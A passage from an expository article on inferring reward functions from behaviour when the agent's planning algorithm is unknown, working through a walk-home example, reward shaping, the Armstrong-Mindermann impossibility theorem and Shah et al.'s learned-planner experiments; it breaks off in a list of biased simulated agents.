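# Inferring reward functions from behaviour when the agent's learning algorithm is unknown

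## What reward inference has to assume about the agent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring what an agent values from what it does. An observer watches the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a computer program, and looks for a reward function that would explain its actions. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Economists and psychologists study a related problem called revealed preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention that biologists have applied IRL to animal behaviour and that engineers use it when a goal is easier to demonstrate than to specify. All such inferences need an assumption about how the agent's values lead to its actions, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model.

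A woman walks home from work through a park, although another route is shorter. She may like the park, she may wrongly believe that the park route is shorter, or she may have started taking it when roadworks closed the other route and kept it up out of habit. An observer can predict tomorrow's walk without knowing which explanation is right, but needs to know in order to help her. If she likes parks, a route-planning assistant should also send her through them in an unfamiliar city. If she is wrong about the distance, it should tell her that the other route is shorter. If she is following a habit, her walks are poor evidence of what she wants.

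Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the traveller knew the café was closed infers that they like going out for walks. Predicting behaviour accurately does little to rule out this sort of error. In another of their examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the actions correctly, and a model with the correct goal but a small flaw elsewhere may well score lower.

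### Rewards, policies and planners

The standard setting for IRL is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

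The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the next state s′, drawn from the transition function, and the next action a′, drawn from the policy. If the agent will act optimally from then on, the highest Q-value in s′ replaces the average over a′, because an optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value.

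The walk home can be modelled as a decision process with three states: the junction outside the office, the park, and home. The street takes 10 minutes. The park route takes 15, with 6 to reach the park and 9 from there to home. Each minute gives a reward of −1, the pleasure of the park adds 7, and there is no discounting. At the junction, the street therefore has a Q-value of −10. The park route has a Q-value of −8, from −6 for the first leg and −9 + 7 = −2 for the second, so it is better even though it takes longer.

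Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term planner for the function p that maps an agent's reward function R to its policy, π = p(R). The planner includes the agent's rationality and all its biases and limits. The observer sees at most π, not R or p. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the agent's behaviour does not constrain R at all without assumptions about p.

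Regret measures how poorly a planner serves the reward it is given. The regret of a policy is the expected reward of the best policy minus the expected reward of the policy the agent follows. For an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly, the comparison is with the best fixed choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to describe agents that improve with experience. A no-regret learner has total regret over T choices that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per choice goes to zero.

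### The inference problem and the Boltzmann formula

Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to state the problem formally, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the decision process except for its reward function, sees optimal behaviour, and must find the reward function the agent is optimising. They gave one algorithm for a fully known policy in a finite set of states, one for large or infinite state spaces in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and one for the more realistic case of a finite number of observed trajectories.

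Suppose that reward depends only on the state. The observed action is then optimal if, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high as it would be under any other action. Oh's lecture notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this condition from the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, the values are linear in the rewards, so each comparison between actions is a linear inequality, and the reward functions that fit the behaviour are those that satisfy every inequality. A reward function that is zero everywhere always fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To address it, they chose a reward function that fits and makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, which a linear program can find efficiently. They presented this rule as a natural heuristic, and it is not guaranteed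 to find the agent's true reward.

The planner in that first version is perfect optimisation, and one evening on the street is enough to contradict it if the park is strictly better. Most later work therefore allows for noise. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s and the Q-values are the optimal ones. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. In the walk home the park leads the street by 2. With β = 0 the walker takes the park on half of all evenings, with β = 0.5 on 73%, with β = 1 on 88%, and with β = 3 on nearly every one.

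An observer who counts 88 park evenings out of 100 can use the formula in reverse. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so the product of β and the lead is about 2. If β is 1, the lead is 2 minutes and the park is worth 7. If β is 0.5, the lead is 4 minutes and the park is worth 9. The same 88 evenings also fit a walker who gets no pleasure from the park but thinks the park route takes 8 minutes when it actually takes 15. With β = 1, she compares −8 with −10, just as the park-lover does, so the observer can't tell the two apart from their choices alone. Over the 100 evenings, the park-lover loses 24 minutes' worth of reward, on the 12 evenings when she took the street, while the mistaken walker loses 440.

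A Bayesian observer can at least consider several explanations of the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines prior knowledge with evidence from the agent's actions to produce a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. But the spread of that distribution reflects uncertainty only among the alternatives the model includes. If the model pairs every reward function with correct beliefs about distance, it excludes the possibility that a walker is mistaken about distance.

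Economists derive nearly the same formula for an agent that makes no mistakes. They use dynamic discrete choice models, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) studies alongside IRL. In these models, every action carries a random extra utility that the agent sees and the analyst does not. The walker might have a sore knee one evening and a friend waiting by the pond the next. She takes the best option each time, and if the extra utilities follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities take the exponential form above. Under this model the 12 street evenings were good decisions, whereas the Boltzmann model treats them as mistakes. The observer has to assume whether an unexplained choice was an error or had an unseen reason, and this assumption is normative because it concerns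 what to treat as the agent's reward.

### What stays ambiguous when the planner is known

Even with the right planner, behaviour leaves some features of the reward undetermined, including its scale and zero point. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no optimal policy, and for a Boltzmann-rational agent it has the same effect as multiplying β by that number. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore set the noise level to 1 and report rewards in the resulting units. Adding a constant to every reward preserves the ranking of policies as long as all policies collect the constant equally often. This condition fails in a task that the agent can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every minute of the walk home makes each minute a gain, so even someone indifferent to the park does best to take the long way round.

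The subtler ambiguity is potential-based shaping. It comes from a paper about speeding up reinforcement learning, where designers like to add small rewards for progress. Such additions can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows a bicycle that pays 1 per step and earns 100 at its goal. Add a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, and riding in a circle becomes better than arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper on which the slides are based, found the additions that are safe. Assign any number Φ(s), a potential, to each state, and add to the reward of a move from s to s′ the amount

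F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the added reward comes from a potential function Φ over states, the agent loses on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering, so it gains nothing extra by going in circles. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for the original problem and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. Each shaped Q-value is therefore the original one minus Φ(s). This shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action and the gaps between actions don't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further knowledge of the decision process, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

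What is a convenience for designers is a limit for observers. Give the park a potential of −10 and the junction and home a potential of 0:

| Move | Original reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to home, by the street | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Junction to park | −6 | −10 | −16 |
| Park to home | −2 | +10 | +8 |

Under the shaped reward, the park route still totals −8 and the street route −10, so a Boltzmann-rational walker still takes the park route on 88% of evenings. But she now hates getting to the park and loves the walk from there to her door. Her choices would not distinguish the shaped reward from the original, however many evenings were observed.

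Either reward works for predicting or assisting the same walker on the same routes, but the choice can matter when the observer uses the reward under other conditions. Suppose the assistant plans with γ = 0.7 per leg of the route. Under the original reward, the park is worth −6 − 1.4 = −7.4 and is still better than the street. Under the shaped reward, it is worth −16 + 5.6 = −10.4 and is worse than the street. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general for the usual behavioural models. Wherever actions affect what happens next, planning with a reward learned under one discount rate may produce the wrong policy under another, however close the two rates are. A change in the transition function causes similar errors. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed that the ambiguity narrows if the observer sees behaviour under the same reward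 with two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments.

How much of the reward remains undetermined also depends on the planner. An optimal walker takes the park every evening whether it is better by 2 minutes or by 200, so her behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. The Boltzmann walker sometimes chooses the worse route, and how often she does so reveals the margin. Skalse and Abate show that, given β, Boltzmann-rational behaviour in a known environment determines the ranking of all policies, whereas optimal behaviour generally determines only which policies are optimal. An observer who needs a single reward function must add a convention. Van der Laan and colleagues discuss the usual one, fixing the reward of a reference action in each state, for instance at zero for an outside option. They also show that some questions can be answered without such a convention.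 For example, shaping changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference in value between two policies.

### Agents that predict, agents that remember, agents that follow routines

Calling the planner a function doesn't specify how the agent computes its choices. Suppose the council locks the far gate of the park for a month, so anyone who sets out that way has to double back and ends up with a reward of −25.

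A model-based agent plans by predicting the outcomes of its actions. If the walker is model-based and reads the notice about the gate, she updates her prediction for the park route, finds that the street is now better, and takes it that same evening. Because her behaviour changes as soon as her knowledge does, an observer who shares that knowledge can infer her reward from how she responds to new information.

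A model-free agent stores a value for each action, learned from past reward, and makes no predictions about outcomes. The best-known example is Q-learning, which after each step moves the stored value some way towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward received, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is the learning rate. Treat each route as one action and let α be 0.1. The notice changes nothing in the stored values. After one evening at the locked gate the value of the park falls from −8 to −9.7, still above the street's −10, so a walker who always takes the higher value goes back the next day and meets the gate again. Only then does the value drop to −11.2 and send her down the street. To an observer who takes her for an informed planner, the second trip looks like a liking for 25-minute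 detours.

The shaping ambiguity also takes a new form in learning agents of this kind. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates, and under nearly all common choice rules they choose each action with the same probability at every stage of learning. So even an observer who watches from the first step cannot distinguish what the agent is rewarded for from what it initially expected.

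Some agents choose among options, which are multi-step routines that each have a rule for when they end. For example, a walker might choose the option "walk home through the park" at a junction and then follow it until she reaches her door. If it starts to rain when she is beside an exit that would save her five minutes, she walks past it. An observer who treats every step as a fresh decision has to conclude that she values being in the rain, but she made her only choice at the junction, before the rain started.

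"Model-free" has a second meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the one above. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), a survey written largely for roboticists, sorts IRL methods into model-based and model-free by whether the method that infers the reward uses a model of how the environment responds to actions. This classification does not depend on how the observed agent makes decisions. A model-free IRL method may assume that the agent is a near-perfect planner, and an observer may use a complete model of the environment to study a Q-learner. Here "model-free agent" refers to the agent, and "model-free IRL method" to the observer's technique.

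### Not knowing the algorithm, its parameters or the agent's beliefs

An observer may not know the agent's algorithm, including whether it plans, remembers or follows routines, and whether it is still learning. Standard IRL assumes the agent is stationary, meaning that its policy does not change during the observation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres she likes. Her early choices are experiments, and a system that treats them as settled preferences will infer the wrong preferences.

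Not knowing the parameters is in principle a milder problem, since the observer knows the form of the planner and only has to fit some numbers, such as β, α or γ. A simulation by Steinhardt and Evans shows the limits of this fitting. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. A fully rational agent would do it on the first day or never, but she does it on the last. In one observer model, she is optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After she has waited six days, this model gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to her than the effort. When she then does the task, the model explains the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate returns almost to its starting point. A second model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to immediate costs, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. Fitting the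 noise parameter did not help the first model because its family of planners did not include procrastination.

Errors in some parameters also do more harm than errors in others. A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, as long as the observer has no independent measure of the reward's units. A wrong discount rate does more harm, as the shaped walk showed. Van der Laan and colleagues take the discount rate as given because choices do not identify it without further assumptions or data.

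The agent's beliefs about the world are a separate unknown. Even if she plans flawlessly and the observer knows her planning parameters exactly, she may be wrong about what her actions will do. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The patient may believe in it, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation points to a different preference. Similarly, an observer who wrongly thinks that an action was available to the agent will infer that she disliked it. More of the same observations will not resolve such cases, but changing what the agent knows sometimes will. If a walker who goes through the park learns that the street is five minutes shorter and switches, she had the distance wrong. If she keeps walking through the park, the observer can set that explanation aside but still has to decide whether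 she likes the park or walks there out of habit.

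## Assuming nothing about the agent

More data may not be enough to distinguish what a person likes from what they do out of habit. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) considers an extreme case, in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy version of the problem and considered it wide open. The table would let an assistant predict and copy the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, the assistant would also need to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano thought a simple model of these mistakes could be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

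### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a set of theorems about this problem. Their observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy π, which picks one action in each state. The unknowns are the reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and the planner p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The observer can already predict every action, so it learns nothing more by watching the agent. Its only remaining task is to choose among the compatible pairs.

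Every reward function R belongs to a planner-reward pair compatible with the observed policy π. For any R and π, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function, so that p(R) = π. The policy constrains the planner only slightly more, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward function belongs to a compatible pair. A Bayesian observer has the same difficulty. To calculate the probability of the policy under a given reward function, the observer has to average over planners, which requires a prior over planners that the behaviour does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as an instance of Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

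The planner in this proof may look like a cheat, but it is one of three that matter later. Suppose the walker from the earlier example decides at the junction according to the weather, and takes the park on dry evenings and the street on wet ones. Her policy has two states, dry and wet, with two actions in each. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit this policy or any other:

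- The indifferent planner returns her policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else.

| Planner | Park, dry | Street, dry | Park, wet | Street, wet | What an assistant maximising this reward would choose |
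|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Either route |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Park when dry, street when wet |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Street when dry, park when wet |

All three pairs predict the same walks. Under the greedy pair she never makes a mistake, so an assistant that adopts it mimics her, as Christiano described. Under the anti-greedy pair she gets every decision wrong, so the assistant sends her through the park in the rain.

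### How much the observer can lose

An assistant that doesn't know the reward might still look for a policy that is tolerable under every candidate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on this for a program whose reward signal may be false. In the paper's example, a household robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower. The shower may have short-circuited its sensor, but without further information the robot can't rule out that the shower reading is right and the reading for baking cakes is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same limit to an observer who sees a possibly irrational version of optimal behaviour. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

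The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the highest total reward that any policy can earn under R, and m the lowest. A policy that earns V under R has a regret of M − V. Under −R, the best policy earns −m and this one earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets sum to M − m, so the larger is at least half of that. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

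On a single evening at the junction, the assistant can lose at most 2 in reward by picking the wrong route, which happens when that route is worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses at most 1 on average, whatever the reward. The theorem implies that no other rule can guarantee a smaller average loss.

The bound assumes that the candidates include both a reward function R and its negative, −R, and that the evidence favours neither. It also concerns the worst case, so an observer with good reason to think −R improbable can expect to do much better. The set of candidates need not be large, however. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states and two candidate rewards, one for being in each state. An agent that doesn't know which reward is right can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses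 half the attainable value under either reward.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Many hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Contrived pairs like the three above are among the simplest, by this measure, that fit the agent's behaviour.

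Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair compatible with the policy has a shortest program of a million bits. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so a program for the policy needs at most a million bits plus a short instruction to apply one to the other. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For instance, it can combine a zero reward with a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy, or a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does with a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. If the instructions take 200 bits altogether, each degenerate pair needs at most 200 bits more than the simplest compatible pair.

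The size of this overhead depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language designed so that the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into any of the degenerate ones, or into its negation, lengthens the shortest program by at most c bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. They rely on intuition to judge how small c has to be, but most ordinary languages can express the conversions briefly. For example, a short loop can pick the action with the highest reward.

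Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time counts as well as length, the greedy planner becomes more complex, because it has to run the policy once for each available action, while the indifferent planner stays simple because it runs the policy only once. Penalising only a complex reward favours the indifferent pair, and penalising only a complex planner favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but still allow mixtures, such as the indifferent pair on dry evenings and the greedy pair on wet ones.

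The most stubborn alternative is the true pair with both parts negated. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p maximises, −p minimises. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the negated pair fits the policy exactly as well as the original. In a c-reasonable language their complexities differ by at most c bits. This makes sense: a program that stores the value of each route and picks the largest is about as long as one that stores the same numbers with a minus sign and picks the smallest. Those c bits do leave room for a preference. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a ten-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one. But the odds would depend on the observer's choice of language, since the agent behaves identically under both pairs.

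A business owner who optimises for profit behaves the same as one who "anti-optimises" for negative profit, so the difference is irrelevant to predicting the owner. A reader commenting on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* doubts that it is relevant at all, but an assistant that plans well and takes negative profit as its reward will bankrupt the business.

### The part that is only conjectured

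These proofs show that some bad explanations are about as simple as the simplest one, but not that the true explanation is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with three arguments.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a true pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In anchoring experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would imply the size of every such error in every situation, whereas the degenerate pairs imply no error anywhere or, for the anti-greedy pair, the same error at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as an error. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour differently, and people who faced the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices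 between gambles, disagreed about the rational answer and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one pair therefore seems to add information that the policy lacks. Finally, they note that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years and haven't found one.

This argument is much weaker than the proofs. Human behaviour is extremely complex, so even a complex planner-reward pair could be the shortest way to generate it. If brains contain something close to a planner and a reward, the shortest program for the policy may use both. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so they would then be slightly more complex than the true pair. Nobody has shown whether brains work like this. The negated pair is a problem either way, because it is always about as complex as the true pair.

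### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that people infer each other's preferences all the time, so the impossibility theorem implies that they must be using such assumptions. He complains that readers instead take the result as one more irrelevant impossibility theorem or as a claim that nobody can know what anyone wants. How many assumptions an observer needs is still an open question.

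One assumption is enough to rule out the negated pair. In a comment on an earlier post by Armstrong, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader proposed requiring that the planner be much better than random at optimising R. If the walker does better than a coin toss under R, she does worse than a coin toss under −R, so this requirement excludes the negated pair. Another commenter asked what would happen if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. An observer who assumed that people do better than random would then conclude that they wanted the terrible future.

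The assumption also fails to rule out the greedy pair, since the agent optimises that pair's reward perfectly. Armstrong replied in the same discussion that any particular bad reward is easy to exclude, but that there are so many that an observer who excluded them one by one would in effect be writing the true reward by hand. The more ambitious replies to the theorem try to get this information from another source.

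### Evidence from beyond the behaviour

An observer could look at how the agent reaches its decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and has her call when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and has her call when that chance is below one half, she wants to lose.

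An observer who reads the code can distinguish two opposite rewards that are both consistent with her action, but only if they know which variable represents the probability of winning. Neurons have no such labels. Inspecting the algorithm therefore rules out the negated pair only if the observer assumes what the algorithm's parts mean.

Sometimes even a complete and clearly labelled algorithm is not enough to infer an agent's reward function. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an agent's whole program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a second button until the outsider flips the switch again, and so on. The switch may be coercing an agent that likes the first button, freeing one that likes the second, or changing what the agent likes.

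Asking people what they want adds no information, because the policy in the theorem already includes everything they would say or write. Armstrong notes that one of the simplest explanations of a psychology library is that perfectly rational people had reasons to produce those words, whether or not the words are true. He hopes that a few labelled examples, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", would let a learning program use the rest of the library as evidence. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for that. For example, he considers anchoring formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. A program might then handle the labelled cases correctly, including the sign of the reward, but make large errors everywhere else.

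Labels can also be rewards. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility result and collect behaviour from tasks in which the reward is already known. They train a network to predict a state's reward from the state and some of this behaviour, reducing the squared difference between the predicted and known rewards. This rules out the negated reward, which would fit the labels badly, and requires no model of the planner. They prove that with enough data the method approaches the best accuracy the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is far from optimal. The guarantee holds only if the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. The method's normative assumption is that someone knows what the demonstrators wanted in the training tasks.

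### One planner in many environments

Observing an agent in different environments narrows the ambiguity about its reward when the observer knows the planner, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that enough variety guarantees a reward that transfers to new environments. One might hope for a similar result when the planner is unknown if a single planner and reward must explain the agent's behaviour in every environment.

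This excludes some bad explanations. Suppose the walker takes the street on a dry evening because the park gate is locked. A greedy planner whose reward is 1 for the park on dry evenings wrongly predicts that the walker takes the park, provided the reward isn't allowed to depend on whether the gate is locked. An indifferent planner, which ignores rewards, can still fit the behaviour by storing a separate policy for each environment. The observer can exclude it by also requiring the same planner to explain several people or tasks with different rewards, since it can't account for differences that come from those rewards.

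If a planner p with reward R matches the agent's behaviour in every environment, so does the negated pair (−p)(−R), because the two minus signs cancel. The same is true when several rewards share a planner and all of them are negated along with it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this ambiguity, unlike the better-known ones in IRL, may remain even when the observer sees the agent in many environments. Methods that learn a planner from data therefore need an assumption that determines the sign. Shah and colleagues' experiments use either tasks with known rewards or a starting point close to rationality. Without such an assumption, a learner would be likely to infer the negative of the true reward, according to *Future directions for ambitious value learning*.

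### The judgements people share

People watching the walker would never suppose that she hates everything she chooses. They would mostly agree about what she likes, and she would probably agree with them. Armstrong accepts this objection in *Is my result wrong*. He suggests that humans have evolved similar "empathy modules", which produce similar estimates of a person's preferences from the same behaviour. With such a module, an observer can infer preferences from behaviour without considering the negated pair. The theorem still holds because the module is an assumption that the observer adds to the behaviour.

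*Preferences as an instinctive stance* compares ascribing preferences to people with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because that helps us predict it. But we ascribe preferences to people partly in order to satisfy them. Accurate predictions don't show that we have ascribed the right preferences to satisfy, because negating both the planner and the reward function gives equally accurate predictions.

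People can use this judgement more easily than they can give it to a program. Programmers who build a clickbait detector choose the examples and decide when the results look right, so in Armstrong's account the detector depends heavily on their own empathy modules. He doesn't object to this, but he expects the results to generalise poorly to unusual situations and to people whose judgements differ. A program also can't simply copy the module from human behaviour, because the module is only one part of what generates that behaviour, and separating it from the rest may raise the original problem again.

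Human judgement also becomes less reliable when the agent isn't human. In *Can You See How I Learn*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of a Q-learning program finding its way across a frozen lake with holes in it, and asked them to think aloud. Some of the 264 resulting statements concerned the program's goals. One inferred goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although the reward contained nothing about safety. The inference is understandable, since a program that falls into a hole does not reach the exit. But it treats safety as a goal in itself rather than a means of reaching the exit, and an assistant that took it literally might choose a long detour to avoid a small risk.

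In a second study, Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table, after telling them how the rewards worked. The arm's reward depended on distance to the target, with a large bonus for delivery, yet observers said it also wanted speed, accuracy and control, and wanted to place the box "safely" for the patient. Both studies had small samples, and the researchers classified what people said but did not score how well they had inferred the reward. In the first study, the researchers may have encouraged human-like explanations by asking what was going on in the agent's "brain". In the second, they dropped that wording and used robots instead of a human-like figure, and observers still described goals that were not in the reward.

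## Learning the agent's planning algorithm from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) argues that any bias an observer writes down in advance will probably be wrong. In its example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who models her as rational apart from random noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. One who assumes she overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to act as the agent's planner and then used it to infer the reward.

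### The assumptions that replace a fixed planner

Since an unrestricted planner can make any reward fit the agent's behaviour, Shah and colleagues assume the agent plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. They think people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he couldn't write down a formal version of this assumption, since a planner that stores a separate policy for each task technically meets it. In practice, the researchers used one network for all tasks and penalised large weights, which favours simple planners.

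A planner shared across tasks doesn't determine the sign of the reward. The observer can determine it by knowing the agent's reward in some of the tasks or by assuming that the agent is close to optimal. Filan mentioned that experimenters can get known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one to someone who maximises expected utility and wants the prize, whereas twice as much money need not be worth twice as much to them.

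### A planner that the observer can run in reverse

Value iteration is a standard method for computing an optimal policy. It gives every state a value V of 0 and then repeats two steps:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ← max Q(s, a)

Here P is the transition function, the sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over actions. In a corridor whose last square gives a reward of 10 per step, each round spreads the effect of that reward by one square. With γ = 0.9, the last square has a value of 10 after one round, and the others have 0. Its neighbour has a value of 9 after two rounds, and the square beyond that has 8.1 after three.

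Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, observed that image-recognition networks perform both steps of value iteration. A convolution layer replaces each number in a grid with a weighted sum of the numbers around it, using the same weights everywhere. If each action has its own weights, equal to the discounted probabilities of landing on each nearby square, this layer computes the Q-values. A max-pooling layer then keeps the highest Q-value for each square. A value iteration network repeats these layers several times and converts the final Q-values into action probabilities. Its weights don't have to match the true probabilities, so it can represent some biases. For an overconfident agent, training could put too much weight on the square the agent is aiming for.

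Tamar and colleagues increased the number of rounds with the size of the grid so that information about the goal could reach every square. Shah and colleagues used ten rounds on a 14-by-14 grid, which Shah told Filan he thought was too few to express optimal planning exactly. The network also allows every action in every state, which *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes as a problem.

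The observer trains the network by comparing its action probabilities with the agent's, using cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives a low probability to what the agent did. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each number in the calculation, including the rewards. The observer can therefore train the planner by adjusting the weights while the rewards stay fixed, or infer the rewards by adjusting them while the weights stay fixed.

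In the walk home, the only unknown reward might be x, the pleasure of the park. Under a Boltzmann planner with β = 1, the park route's total reward exceeds the street route's by x − 5. If the observer starts with x = 5, the planner predicts the park on 50% of evenings, but the walker takes it on 88%. The slope of the loss with respect to x is the predicted share minus the observed share, or −0.38, so a step size of 1 raises the guess to 5.38. Further steps bring it towards 7, where the prediction matches the behaviour. If tasks with known rewards had instead produced the planner of the mistaken walker, who thinks the park route takes 8 minutes, the same procedure would give x = 0.

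In a value iteration network, the gradient passes back through every iteration. Max-pooling sends it only to the action with the highest value, and convolution distributes it among nearby squares according to their weights. A wrong prediction on one square can therefore change the inferred reward of a square several moves away.

### With and without known rewards

Shah and colleagues tried to infer an agent's rewards from its policies in 8,000 tasks. Their first algorithm is also given the rewards for 7,000 of those tasks. It uses them to train a model of how the agent plans, then keeps the model fixed while inferring the rewards for the remaining 1,000.

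The other algorithm is given none of the agent's rewards. It simulates an optimal agent in 7,000 further tasks and trains the planner network to imitate that agent. It then freezes the planner and makes a first estimate of the real agent's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour more closely. This last step does not measure how far the planner has moved from optimality. As Filan pointed out, the strength of the near-optimality assumption therefore depends on details such as the step size and the length of training. Shah replied that this was the first approach he had tried, and agreed that penalising distance from the optimal planner's weights seemed better.

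### Results on twelve simulated agents

The tasks were random gridworlds, in which an agent moves between squares or stays where it is. Seven squares had a positive or negative reward, walls filled up to half the grid, and a move sometimes slipped sideways. Besides an optimal agent, there were five biased ones:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way.
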